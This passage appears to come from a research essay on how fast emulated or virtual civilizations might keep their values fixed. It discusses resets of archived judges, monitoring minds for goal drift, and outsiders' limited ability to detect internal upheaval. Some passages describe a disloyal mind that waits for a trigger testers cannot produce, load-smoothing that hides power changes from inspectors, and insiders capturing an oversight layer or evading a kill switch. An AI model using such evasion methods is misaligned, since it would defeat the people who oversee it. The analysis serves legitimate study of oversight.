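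Finnveden and colleagues point out that human values change with hunger, age, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Designers might remove some of these influences from an artificial mind, but an official who never learned anything could not do her job. She could learn without changing her goals if they were stored in a separate file, but human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), Hanson likewise doubts that the values of a large mind can easily be separated from the rest of it. He adds that different parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, and that finding and removing the resulting differences in values could be expensive.

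A repair system also needs a correct answer to check against. It can compare a damaged file with other copies, but a judgement on a new moral problem has no earlier version.

A goal can lose its meaning even if nobody changes it. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that defines its goal in terms of its model of the world and then adopts a better model. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might want to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. Atoms are not fundamental or clearly defined objects in quantum physics, so after learning quantum physics, the agent may have no way to tell which states of the world satisfy its goal.

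De Blanc proposes translating the new model back into the old one. The translation maps each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and the agent gives the new state the average of the old states' scores, weighted by their probabilities. To find this translation, a program searches for mappings in both directions that let each model predict the other's behaviour and observations as closely as possible.

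He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four squares, then discovers it has five. The best translation in ten runs matched the ends correctly and divided the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares, so the agent would still go to the right end.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It handles only one class of models and would take too much computation for large ones. The corridor is also an easy case because the two models are so similar. If founders promise one vote to every person, and their successors learn to copy, merge and pause themselves, there may be no close match for the founders' idea of a person. A mind with a thousand copies could count as one person or as a thousand, and the founders' idea does not determine which.

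An agent could avoid this problem if its goal referred only to a signal it received, as in Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because the signal would only stand in for the outcomes people care about, and the agent might manipulate it.

### Minds that never grow old

If experience can change a mind, an institution can limit how much experience its powerful minds have. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes a simple way to do this. The institution saves an emulation after thorough testing, makes copies when it needs work done, and deletes each copy before its values have time to diverge. Shulman calls a group of related emulations who accept such sacrifices for shared aims a superorganism. Billions of copies of one saved state could staff an army, a civil service and a police force, with one officer for each resident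 if necessary. This method could enforce a liberal constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime.

Short-lived copies suit routine work. For difficult decisions, *AGI and Lock-in* suggests starting a copy of an archived judge who holds the original values, explaining the case and asking for a ruling. The next case goes to a new copy of the same judge.

A judge who runs for one subjective day has only one day in which to drift, however old the civilization is. The random-walk model, in which values typically move *σ*√*τ* in *τ* subjective years, shows how much difference this makes:

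| Who makes the decision | Drift after 100 subjective years | After 10,000 | After 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official at the end of an unbroken line, each trained by the last | 10*σ* | 100*σ* | 1,000*σ* |
| An archived judge who studies for a year | 1*σ* | 1*σ* | 1*σ* |
| An archived judge who runs for one day | 0.05*σ* | 0.05*σ* | 0.05*σ* |

The officials drift because each passes on the accumulated changes of all the others. The judges' errors do not accumulate, because every judge starts from the same file. Running a judge also takes little energy and time. At 20 joules per subjective second, a judge uses about half a kilowatt-hour per subjective day, and at a million times human speed that day lasts less than a tenth of an external second.

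One judge might still reach an odd conclusion by chance. To reduce that risk, the institution can start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders, and take a majority vote. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of ruling badly, the chance that a majority of eleven will do so is about 0.03%. But copies of one mind are likely to share weaknesses, and a larger panel won't help if every copy falls for the same misleading argument. Finnveden and colleagues would treat it as a warning if the verdict changed with the order of the arguments, or if a less informed copy strongly objected to a more informed one.

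Some jobs need long experience. A researcher may have to study a problem for years, so resetting her every evening would be useless. The institution could instead have copies who know less about the subject decide whether to approve each of her designs. They might not recognize the best design, but they could reject a dangerous one. The institution could also use software that monitors parts of her mind and reports a change in her goals without revealing the argument behind it, so the argument could not change the supervisors' minds too.

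Minds that run for a long time are harder to test. To learn how an official behaves after a century in office, testers have to run a copy through a simulated century, which takes as much computation as a real one. If a mind resets every day, they need to simulate only days. Even then, a disloyal mind might wait for a signal that testers cannot produce. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of the factors of a very large number, which are hard to find but easy to check. Supervising the mind closely whenever something unprecedented appears would reduce this danger, as would tools for reading the mind directly.

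The institution would also have to decide whether to interpret its values centrally or locally. If each office interpreted them separately, small differences could grow into conflicts. With a central panel of judges, local officials would only need to want to follow its rulings and ask when they were unsure. But then a fault in the panel would affect everyone, and distant offices might wait too long for an answer.

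If a question keeps dividing the judges or changing their values, a cautious institution could refuse to consider it. It could choose an option that is safe but not ideal, and use simple AI systems to recognize and block the argument that caused the trouble if it came up again. Finnveden and colleagues observe that even incoherent values might last if nobody examined them closely. If a society did examine its values, they might change in a predictable direction. If moral truths exist and careful thinkers tend to discover them, societies with different starting values could end up agreeing. A wide variety of values could then stay fixed only if societies refused some philosophical inquiry.

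### Resetting a whole society

Karnofsky imagines a stronger safeguard, in which whoever controls a virtual environment programs it to reset, entirely or in part, if a key feature changes, such as who holds power or which religion is dominant. He finds this frightening by default, though he can imagine good uses, such as protecting human rights.

The amount of history such a system would erase depends on how far back each reset goes. Suppose the key feature has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing in each subjective year. Over a million subjective years, the system would make about a hundred resets. If each reset restored the society to its state one year earlier, the resets would erase about a hundred years. If each restored the founding state, the average run would last 10,000 years, and about one run in 22,000 would reach 100,000 years.

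Short resets may not work, however. If a revolution follows decades of debt and resentment, as in Tokugawa Japan, a society restored to the previous year will still have the debts and resentment, and the revolution may start again. The controllers would have to go back to a time before these had built up, or remove their causes. They would also have to change something about the restored society or its surroundings, because a computer that runs the same program from the same state with the same inputs will repeat the same events.

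The system also needs a measurable definition of the feature it protects. A state religion could keep its name, temples and number of believers while its priests gradually replaced every doctrine. If the system checked only the number of believers, it would never reset.

### Explaining the world to an archived judge

A judge from the distant past has to learn about the present before she can rule on it. One day is enough only if little has changed or the case needs little background. If she needs one day of study for every century since the founding, then after 10,000 years she needs about a hundred days and typically drifts 0.5*σ*. After a million years, she needs 27 years and typically drifts about 5*σ*. Her drift now grows with the civilization's age, though it is still far less than the 1,000*σ* of an unbroken line of officials over the same million years.

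If the founders would disown a judge whose values had moved 20*σ* from theirs, this method would stop working after about 15 million subjective years, or 15 external years at a million times human speed. A human-like judge might grow inflexible sooner, since a hundred years of study, at one day per century of history, would cover less than four million years. Better summaries would help, because most cases do not require all of history.

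But the people who write the summaries gain power over the judge. Suppose the founders promised to protect the humans outside, and the current rulers want to take some of the humans' electricity. The rulers could tell the judge that the humans had agreed, without mentioning that the humans would have lost their medical systems if they had refused. The judge might then rule in the rulers' favor even though her values were exactly the founders'.

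*AGI and Lock-in* suggests giving different summaries to different copies, and letting some of them decide what the others should hear. This makes manipulation harder if the copies can examine the original records. It does little good if the rulers control all the records, or if they decide which cases reach the judges and never wake them. An institution could wake the judges on a fixed schedule and let them choose what to investigate, but they would need more time to do so and would therefore drift more.

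Formation Research suggests using resets for the opposite purpose, to prevent lock-in. A digital ruler would be restarted regularly, because a ruler with old goals and knowledge might not be able to regain control of a changed world. A reset can preserve a regime or end it, depending on what else survives. A police force can replace its officers every day if the command structure and records remain, but a sole ruler who forgets the last thousand years may have no government left.

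### Whether resets wrong the minds involved

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that frequently resetting human minds would raise severe ethical problems. They suggest that designers might create minds that resets would not harm. They also warn that unscrupulous rulers could use these methods despite the ethical objections.

Shulman relies on members of the superorganism agreeing to their own deletion. He cites a survey in which philosophers considered a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Someone who cares mainly about psychological similarity might think being replaced by yesterday's copy is no worse than forgetting a night out.

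That comparison is less convincing for longer periods. The copy in the survey keeps all the person's memories, while a reset destroys whatever the mind has learned since its state was saved, and perhaps the friendships it has formed. An official who loses ten years loses much more than one who loses a day. Archived judges face a further problem, because a founder might agree once to be copied and questioned, and later generations might then start and delete her millions of times in circumstances she never imagined.

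An institution could choose only minds who sincerely accept these terms, but then people with unusual views about death would hold all its important posts. They might interpret a rule about protecting life differently from the founders who wrote it.

### Would competitors let it last?

The case for lock-in assumes that the institution has no serious rivals. *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (Hanson, 2021) argues that competition would make large-scale resets "crazy expensive". In its scenario, emulations do nearly all the work, including building, powering and cooling their own computers. A virtual world whose residents spent their time acting out an unchanging story would lose to worlds whose residents worked. Replacing today's workers with copies from generations ago would also be costly, because the old copies would know only how to do old jobs. A government could cheaply prevent changes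 to something that barely affected output, such as the colour of virtual wallpaper, but using spies and censorship would put it at a disadvantage.

Hanson concludes that lasting totalitarian rule would need a government of the whole civilization, or defence so much easier than attack that a local government could ignore its rivals. He worries about both, but argued in the later discussion that resettable environments do nothing to bring either about. He also thinks reading the surface of emulated minds would add little to listening to everything they say. Rebels could talk indirectly, and some enforcers would be lazy, corrupt or rebellious themselves.

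Karnofsky replied in the comments on *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* that if either condition held, lock-in would worry him much more with resettable digital settlements than with today's technology. He described a full reset as an extreme case and said a government could reset people's minds but keep the results of their research, which would make it more competitive. He also argued that keeping some features of a society fixed might barely reduce its competitiveness, since modern states with very different ideologies and human rights records have remained economic and military rivals.

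Hanson is right that a reset button cannot defeat an invading army. Karnofsky's reply still matters, because a government without rivals could use resets to turn a temporary hold on power into a lasting one. How likely rivals are to disappear remains in dispute, and resets might affect that too. Shulman suggests that states that distrust each other could set up joint inspection teams whose members are regularly reset to earlier saved versions of themselves. Each state could then let the teams search its territory without fearing that a rival would learn its secrets. Such inspections could enforce a treaty, and a large enough network of treaties could become a government of the whole civilization.

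In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubts that shared values would lead to organization on that scale. Successful species and human groups often achieve strong loyalty within a family or team, but much less across a nation, and property rights and contracts already provide many of the same benefits. Relying on brief copies of one mind would also reduce innovation, because copies who adapt to different jobs cannot easily merge what they have learned. Shulman expects brief copies to raise productivity in routine work, since an employer could save a worker at peak alertness and use a fresh copy for each short task. Both could be right, because fresh copies could help in brief, repetitive jobs and hurt where experience matters.

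Competition might limit how a society's values can develop. Like Hutter, Karnofsky thinks continued competition might favour minds that do little but strive for resources. Observers could predict those values even though nobody would have chosen them. He contrasts this outcome with a world that deliberately protects diversity and even some randomness.

A civilization that looks still from outside isn't expanding, and one government may control everyone inside, so it might be able to keep inefficient rules. That depends on how it gets its electricity. Its residents can spend a million years preserving their founders' way of life if outsiders supply electricity and ask for nothing in return. But if the civilization pays for electricity by selling its residents' work, it has to compete with other sellers, and Hanson's objection applies.

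### What can stay fixed while the rest changes

Stopping all technological and social change would remove most of the need to interpret old values, but it would end most of the society's history. A civilization that stopped before developing space travel could also die out, because it would be stuck on Earth as the Sun grew hotter. Most societies would have more reason to fix a few features and let the others change.

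| Feature | How a society could keep it fixed | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A stored text or mind | Many copies and regular repair | One fault damages every copy |
| A narrow rule that software can check, such as a limit on copying | Automatic enforcement by the maintenance layer | Residents find a way around it that the founders did not foresee |
| The values of the final judges | A fresh start for every case | Others control what the judges learn |
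| A procedure for making changes, such as voting | Loyal guards who protect the procedure and accept any result | Residents redefine who counts as a voter |
| The meaning of a broad value, such as fairness | A central panel of archived judges | The founders' concepts no longer fit the world |
| What ordinary residents value | Frequent resets or an end to new experience | Any learning between resets changes their minds |

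The features near the top are the easiest to keep fixed. The founders could preserve an exact record of their values for billions of years even if nobody else shared them. They could also enforce a limit on copying while languages, religions and family life changed completely.

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution might be better off allowing only changes that come from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Archived judges could protect a rule that all major changes require a vote, without influencing the result. They would also need to protect the definition of a voter. Otherwise a majority could vote to exclude the minority, and later elections would follow the founders' procedure but exclude people the founders had meant to protect.

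## What does stability seen from outside reveal about the inside?

A civilization that fixes a few features and lets the rest change may look the same to its neighbours as one where nothing changes, or one whose safeguards failed long ago. Outsiders can measure the machine and watch how the civilization treats them, but to learn anything about the society inside, they have to know which of these observations an upheaval would change.

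### What outsiders can observe

Some outsiders can observe a civilization more closely than others. A caretaker can put a meter on the power cable, a neighbouring state can photograph the site and count deliveries, and an astronomer may have only a point of light. *The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the traces of technology that astronomers could look for, including energy use, large structures, signals and interstellar travel. Nearly all of these are traces of engineering and carry little information about politics.

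| What outsiders can observe | What they learn from it | Would an internal war change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Power use | How much energy the computers draw | Not if the processors stay busy |
| Waste heat | Total energy use, and how warm the radiators are | Not if power use stays level |
| Size and construction | Whether the civilization is adding hardware | Only if one side controls the builders |
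| Signals | That messages are passing, and perhaps how many | Perhaps their number |
| Repairs and purchases | How fast parts wear out | Only if the fighting damages hardware |
| Behaviour towards others | Whether it keeps treaties, pays bills and answers messages | Only if one side controls contact with outsiders |

Software minds could fight a war by deleting one another, copying themselves and seizing processors. When the winners take over the losers' processors, the same chips keep drawing the same power. Owners have a reason to keep chips busy in both war and peace, because idle hardware still costs money.

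Even mass deletion might not be visible from outside. If a mind takes up one petabyte, Landauer's principle sets the minimum heat for erasing it at about 0.00002 joules. Erasing fifty million minds would release at least 1,200 joules, which a one-gigawatt power station supplies in about a millionth of a second. Real memory might release a million times more heat per bit, but that is still only about one second of the station's output. A power meter also couldn't show how many minds had survived, since the same power can run a large population slowly or a small one quickly.

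Engineers already hide changes in computers' power use from the electricity grid. The chips that train a large AI model compute in step, pause to exchange results and compute again, so the power used by a job on 50,000 chips might swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) describes a ten-kilowatt prototype that smooths these swings with electrical filters and a battery. When the computers' power use suddenly fell by 80%, the power drawn from the grid changed gradually over tens of seconds. For a virtual civilization running at a million times human speed, thirty seconds is about a subjective year.

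A battery cannot hide a lasting fall in average power, because it eventually fills up. Jensen and colleagues also describe software that gives chips filler work whenever their power drops below a target. This wastes energy, but it could hide a lasting fall for as long as electricity was available. A civilization that had lost half its population could then draw as much power as before.

Outsiders can still learn something from a power meter if nobody smooths the load. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method for detecting undeclared AI training with a meter that the operator does not control. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them. It recognizes the rhythm of training, so other work with a similar rhythm would also trigger it. The paper acknowledges that energy storage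 could flatten the measured load, unless inspectors put a meter between the storage and the computers.

To detect a civil war in this way, outsiders would need to know its rhythm, which nobody has recorded. They would also need fast instruments, because a meter that takes two readings a second would measure a society running at a million times human speed only once every six subjective days.

Waste heat gives outsiders a second way to measure energy use. *Slysh haloes* (2026), a paper about the heat from very cold computers, lists only two ways to stop energy from coming out as heat: storing it or beaming it away. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018), a workshop report, expresses the energy balance as

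*α* + *ε* = *γ* + *ν*

where *α* is the starlight a civilization collects, *ε* is energy from other sources, *γ* is waste heat and *ν* is energy that leaves in other forms, such as radio signals. By measuring the heat, outsiders might therefore estimate total energy use, as *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) suggests. None of the four terms depends on what the civilization used the energy for. The NASA report adds that waste heat does not generally show how efficiently the technology works.

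Motives are just as hard to infer. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), a civilization must shed waste heat whatever its intentions. The paper also suggests that a swarm of energy collectors around a star could arise from the growing demands of many separate subcultures. Therefore, even an enormous structure is weak evidence of a single government.

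The temperature of the radiators is more informative about the computers. Landauer's minimum falls with temperature, so a civilization might prefer to compute at low temperatures, but it would then need much larger radiators. Radiating one gigawatt takes about two square kilometres of surface at 300 kelvin and about 22,000 square kilometres at 30 kelvin. *Slysh haloes* notes that past searches looked almost entirely for technology at about 100 to 600 kelvin and so could have missed colder computers. If outsiders saw a civilization's radiators grow and cool while its power stayed level, they might infer that it was computing more efficiently, but they could not infer who had benefited.

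Some observations don't even show that anyone is still there. Vidal and colleagues point out that traces of technology can survive long after a civilization dies out, and the lifetime in their equation is that of the trace. Automatic systems could keep paying bills and replacing chips for a society that no longer existed.

### Messages that look like noise

Intercepting a civilization's messages would probably reveal little about it if they were efficiently encoded. Any part of a message that the receiver can predict wastes capacity, so efficient messages contain no predictable patterns and look random to anyone who does not know the encoding.

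Lachmann, Newman and Moore (2004), in *The Physical Limits of Communication*, extended this result to radio and light. They imagined a box with perfectly reflecting walls that holds electromagnetic radiation, where each possible state of the radiation stands for one message. For a given average energy, the mix of states that carries the most information has the same spectrum as black-body radiation, the glow of a perfect absorber at a single temperature. Opening one end of the box sends the message, and the energy available to the sender sets the message's apparent temperature. With a transmitter and receiver of one square metre each, one metre apart, a single watt could carry up to 1.6 × 10²¹ bits per second.

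Lachmann and colleagues call this a thought experiment, because they found an upper limit but no way to reach it. *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate* (2017) disputes their claim that such a signal would pass for a natural source. A perfect black-body spectrum would look suspicious, because almost no natural source has one. Among 789,593 stars in one sky survey, astronomers found only 17 that matched a black body within measurement error. Practical senders would also avoid frequencies that interstellar gas absorbs, which would leave sharp gaps in the spectrum.

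This dispute is about whether outsiders could tell that a signal was artificial. Even if they could, they would not know its contents. Compressed or encrypted traffic on an ordinary cable is similar, since a declaration of war and a family photograph both look like random bits. The amount of traffic might change during a war, but the operator could hide that by sending bits at a constant rate and adding filler when there were no messages.

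### What silence shows

Suppose outsiders watch a civilization for a century and see nothing unusual. The derivation below is new and unpublished, though it uses standard statistics for rare events.

Let upheavals happen at a rate of *r* per subjective year, and let each have a chance *q* of becoming visible outside. This includes the chance that somebody notices. Visible upheavals then happen at a rate of *r* × *q*, and

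chance of seeing nothing in *T* subjective years = e^(−*rqT*)

If *rqT* were above about 3, the chance of seeing nothing would be below 5%. Observers who have seen nothing can therefore say with 95% confidence that

*rq* < 3 / *T*

At a million times human speed, a quiet external century lasts 10⁸ subjective years, so *rq* is below about 3 in 10⁸. This limits the product but not *r* on its own.

| Average time between upheavals | Upheavals in the quiet century | Highest chance that each becomes visible |
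|---|---|---|
| 300 subjective years | 330,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 subjective years | 10,000 | About 1 in 3,000 |
| 1 million subjective years | 100 | About 1 in 33 |
| 33 million subjective years | 3 | No limit |

The first row is close to the average lifespan of historical empires. A society with upheavals that frequent would have gone through about 330,000 of them while outsiders saw none. If every upheaval were visible from outside, seeing none would mean that they happened less than once in 33 million subjective years.

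Outsiders who care only about their own calendar can ignore how fast the society runs. If they see no upheavals for a century, they can infer that the rate of visible upheavals is below about three per external century, whether the society lived through a hundred subjective years in that time or a hundred million.

The calculation assumes that *r* and *q* stay constant and that upheavals are independent, but both assumptions may be false. Upheavals can come in clusters, and the barrier that hides one will probably hide the next. If a single firewall hid all 330,000 upheavals, outsiders have seen one firewall hold for a century rather than 330,000 independent successes, and its failure could expose every later upheaval.

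Outsiders also need to know the speed-up, which they cannot work out from power use alone. If the society ran at only 1,000 times human speed, the quiet century would contain 100,000 subjective years. If upheavals came every 300 subjective years, up to about 1 in 110 of them could then be visible from outside.

Another bias arises because observers who die in an upheaval cannot report it. Suppose only one visible upheaval in a hundred leaves the outsiders alive and still watching. If the survivors have seen no upheavals, their record limits only the rate of upheavals that observers survive, so the limit on *rq* becomes a hundred times looser. If no observer ever survives a visible upheaval, all surviving observers will have seen none, however great the danger. Astronomers who study only civilizations that still exist have a similar problem if most of the others destroyed themselves.

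A gradual change might not count as an upheaval. Tokugawa Japan kept its form of government while wealth and belief shifted, and a virtual society could change in the same way without affecting *r* or *q*.

### Calm or sealed

A long silence makes a turbulent society with a leaky barrier very unlikely. The remaining explanations are that little happens inside, or that a great deal happens and almost none of it gets out.

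More silence does little to distinguish a calm society from a sealed one, whose upheavals rarely show outside. Suppose an observer at first gives equal odds to three kinds of society. A calm one has an upheaval every billion subjective years, and half of its upheavals are visible from outside. A sealed one has an upheaval every 300 subjective years, but only one in ten million is visible. A leaky one has upheavals as often as the sealed one, but one in a thousand is visible. If the society runs at a million times human speed, the chance that the observer sees no upheaval in a century is 95% for the calm society, 97% for the sealed one and practically zero for the leaky one. After a century with no visible upheaval, the observer can rule out the leaky society but should still give nearly equal odds to the other two.

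To learn more, outsiders need a separate estimate of *q*, which they could get from drills. The operators could cause a known disturbance, such as moving a whole city's minds to other processors at once, without telling the people who watch the meters. If the watchers noticed ten out of a hundred drills, *q* would be around 10%. A quiet century would then mean that upheavals happened less than once in about three million subjective years, which would be good evidence of a calm society.

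Drills are much worse at proving that a barrier is tight. If the watchers noticed none of a hundred drills, they could conclude only that *q* was probably below 3%. They would need about 300,000 unnoticed drills to show that it was below 1 in 100,000. A drill may also differ from a real upheaval, whose winners might try to hide what they had done.

Outsiders could ask the residents directly, but every answer would pass through the maintenance layer. If the layer's operators wanted to hide an upheaval, they could block the answer or write a reassuring one themselves.

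### How the layer could stay constant

A sealed civilization needs a maintenance layer that keeps working the same way while the society it hosts changes. Human institutions offer a partial model. Sandberg observes that many have layers that change at different speeds, such as a constitution that changes more slowly than laws, policies, social norms and fashions. This lets people observe and control the faster layers. Similarly, a maintenance layer need not change whenever a government falls.

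In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) mathematically analysed similar systems, which they called nearly decomposable because their parts have strong internal links but weak links to each other. They showed that such a system's short-run and long-run behaviour can be analysed separately.

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) explains the idea with a building that loses no heat to the outside. Thick walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room are almost equally warm after a few hours, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

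In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on the other rooms only through their overall temperature, and which cubicle was warm at the start no longer matters. Once each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperature.

In a virtual society, the equivalent of a thermometer might be a reading of each city's total power use, storage and number of running minds. The layer would not need data on who governed the city or what its people believed. If the society affected the layer only through these totals, and the totals stayed level, the layer could run unchanged through any number of revolutions.

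Weak links still add up over time. Suppose, for illustration, that each subjective year the residents push the layer's rules in some direction by a millionth of the distance to a complete rewrite. The table shows the result at a million times human speed.

| External time | If pushes go in random directions | If all pushes go in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.005% of a rewrite | 0.27% of a rewrite |
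| One year | 0.1% of a rewrite | A complete rewrite |
| One century | 1% of a rewrite | A complete rewrite, after the first year |

Disputes that cancel out hardly affect the rules, even over a hundred million subjective years. But a wish that every generation shares, such as for more electricity, would rewrite them within one external year. The "short run" must be measured by the society's clock, so a link that looks safely weak to its human designers may not be weak enough.

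Fisher and Ando (1962) note in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems* that the theorems strictly apply to linear systems, in which doubling a cause doubles its effect, though Fisher had extended the main results to one class of nonlinear systems. Revolutions are often nonlinear, because a slightly larger crowd can make the difference between a failed protest and a new government. Fisher and Ando also warn that an analysis may be of little use if it treats something as independent of the system when the system affects it. Engineers would make this mistake if they assumed the layer was fixed while residents were quietly influencing its staff.

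*Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) found that the accuracy of the approximation depends partly on the maximum degree of coupling between the parts, so a low average degree of coupling does not ensure accuracy. A layer that had little contact with most residents could still be unsafe if one of its administrators took orders from a faction.

### Who runs the layer, and who could capture it?

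Somebody has to replace failed chips, fix software and decide what counts as an emergency. Each possible operator has a different weakness.

| Who runs the layer | Can they follow events? | How insiders might capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Humans outside | No; at a million times human speed, an hour's meeting lasts 114 subjective years | Persuade, bribe or mislead them |
| Fixed software | Yes, if its designers foresaw the event | Find a flaw in it |
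| Minds as fast as the residents | Yes | Win them over across generations |
| Fresh copies of an archived mind | Yes, after a briefing | Control the briefing |

The last two rows raise the problem of keeping overseers' values fixed. A society that solved it would still have to maintain the machinery. Chips wear out within years of external time, and by then the residents may have had a million subjective years to study engineering. They would probably be much better than anyone else at designing replacements. If the operators accept their designs, the residents have a way into the layer, even if its guards are loyal. If the operators refuse, the layer stays independent but relies on old technology that the residents understand better than the operators.

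Even unchanging software is at risk if the residents have long enough to examine it. If each subjective year brings a one-in-a-million chance that someone finds a usable flaw, the chance of a discovery within a century at human speed is 0.01%. At a million times human speed, it is 63% within one external year. Automatic repairs could reduce this risk, but the repair system might have flaws too.

Loyal residents might expose some plots. Sandberg points out that secrets have half-lives, because people disclose, leak or steal them. Suppose the secret of a plot has a half-life of ten subjective years and the plot needs twenty years of preparation. The plot has a 25% chance of staying secret throughout its preparation, which takes about ten external minutes at a million times human speed. If ten independent groups tried one after another, at least one plot would have a 94% chance of staying secret,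 and all ten attempts would take less than two external hours. If everyone inside supported a plan, it would not need to be kept secret from other residents.

The layer might also lose control without being captured. Sandberg writes that in fast systems the controller may be too slow to track events or work out a response, the parts may behave badly together although each works well alone, or they may fail to coordinate. He warns that a break between slow and fast layers means nobody has meaningful control, and suggests that such a break may have contributed to the financial crisis because regulators did not understand how financial products were changing. Similarly, a maintenance layer could receive perfect data on every transaction and still fail to recognize a new form of slavery.

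How much the layer must understand depends on its job. Simple software could limit total power, block unauthorized copying and control the cables to the outside world. It would not need to understand the society, so it could stay the same for a very long time. A layer that protected residents from oppression would need to know what they were doing to one another and how their institutions worked. That would require much closer contact with residents, giving them more opportunities to influence the layer.

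Designers therefore have to trade stability against how much outsiders can learn about the residents' lives. The layer that is easiest to keep constant responds to very little of what happens inside, so its constancy is weak evidence of how they live.

### How much warning would outsiders get?

Outsiders care most about whether a peaceful civilization will remain peaceful towards them. The answer depends on whether insiders can alter the layer.

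If they can, the civilization's outward behaviour can change as fast as its politics. Suppose a society runs at a million times human speed. Its power readings look normal at noon on Monday, and at noon on Tuesday it unexpectedly demands more electricity. The residents may have spent 2,700 subjective years preparing that demand. If the outsiders take another day to agree on an answer, the residents have another 2,700 years to prepare for a refusal.

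Evidence of past calm also goes out of date quickly in this case. A report from last week describes a society as it was about 19,000 subjective years ago, which is longer than the history of farming. An astronomer a hundred light-years away sees the society as it was a hundred million subjective years ago. The record of calm may still be accurate for those earlier societies, but the present one may have different rulers and aims, and better technology.

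Outsiders would have more time to respond if an attack required physical action. Sandberg explains that the outside world is sluggish for a fast controller, partly because larger machines tend to respond more slowly. If a crane takes a minute to lift a load, a resident running at a million times human speed waits nearly two subjective years. An attack that required new factories might take external months to prepare, and neighbours could watch the construction. An attack through existing networks, such as shutting down a power grid, might give no warning. Outsiders could improve their chances by keeping large machines and weapons off any network the civilization can reach.

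They could also decide in advance what to do. Sandberg notes that people may still have time to start a prepared plan when events move too quickly for careful deliberation. An automatic system might cut the civilization's power if its computers tried to take over outside equipment. But residents who learned of the plan would have thousands of subjective years to find a way around it, and a false alarm could stop or destroy an innocent society.

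If insiders cannot alter the layer, past calm is a better guide to the future, because outward behaviour then depends mainly on the layer's hardware, rules and operators, which change in external time. If a layer has worked for an external century, Gott's rule again gives it about a 1% chance of failing in the next external year, however fast the society inside runs.

Outsiders cannot tell from a quiet record which case applies, because insiders who had taken control of the layer might keep its readings normal until they were ready to act. Outsiders would have to examine how the layer was built, who can change it and whether its reports match measurements that its operators cannot alter. Kimpson and colleagues similarly favour external meters because inspectors can use them without trusting the operator or the operator's hardware. An independent power meter would catch false reports of the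 layer's power use, but not false reports about anything else.

A trustworthy outward-facing layer would not show outsiders how the residents were living. It could go on keeping treaties and answering messages politely while one faction inside enslaved all the others.

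## Does internal change matter if the civilization survives?

A virtual civilization could keep its treaties for a thousand external years while its residents came to despise everything its founders believed. Whether anything has gone wrong depends on what the civilization was supposed to preserve. Some people would be satisfied if it survived with its options open. Others would want the founding values to persist, and still others would welcome new values if the residents had reached them freely.

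### Survival with options open

Under the best-known standard based on survival, a civilization must do more than stay alive. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, argues that humanity can lose its potential through extinction, permanent collapse, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilization remains intact but is stuck in a form with little or no value.

The forum post *What is existential security* describes Ord's goal of existential security, a state in which the risk of such a catastrophe is low and stays low. The risk need not be zero, but the total over the whole future has to be small, so Ord proposes a fixed risk budget for all later generations to share. At a steady 1% per century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If the risk fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81%, humanity would have about a 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

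According to a footnote in the post, any other unit of time would work, but a fast society has to specify whether it means subjective or external centuries. At a million times human speed, a hundred subjective centuries pass in less than four external days. But if the risk falls by a tenth each subjective century, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is still about 90% at any speed. Ord's budget is a total probability, so it doesn't depend on how time is measured.

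Drift can destroy a civilization's potential without ending the civilization, but only if it closes off better futures. Suppose a virtual society abolishes elections, lives under a tyranny for 500 subjective years and then overthrows it. The society has kept its potential. It would have lost that potential if the tyrants had made their rule permanent, even though the computers running the society still worked.

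Ord also distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants from those that some people impose on the rest and those that most residents want. Drift could easily produce the kind that residents want, because people whose values had changed might see nothing to escape from. Competition for computing power might even favour minds without experiences, leaving a busy civilization with nobody to benefit from it.

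By this standard, a civilization with constant size and power use is a stable end state only if its total risk is low and its residents can still correct their mistakes. Even then, "end state" is a poor description, because Ord treats security as the first of three phases, followed by a long period of reflection and then an attempt to fulfil humanity's potential.

The standard has a serious gap. It measures only what a civilization could still become, so a million subjective years of slavery would not count as a loss if the slaves were eventually freed and the society recovered.

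### Keeping the founding values

People who build a civilization for a purpose may want more than an open future. *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, Foresight Institute's summary of a talk by Hanson, explains that ordinary decision theory separates values from beliefs about facts and expects the beliefs to change as people learn. Someone who cares about a goal now therefore has a reason to stop her successors from abandoning it.

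Donors face the same problem. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* lists value drift, extinction, and expropriation as reasons to discount the future. If a foundation keeps its money but starts funding something its donor opposed, the donor has lost about as much as if a government had seized the money. Similarly, founders who built a virtual state to protect the humans outside would gain little from its survival if it stopped protecting them.

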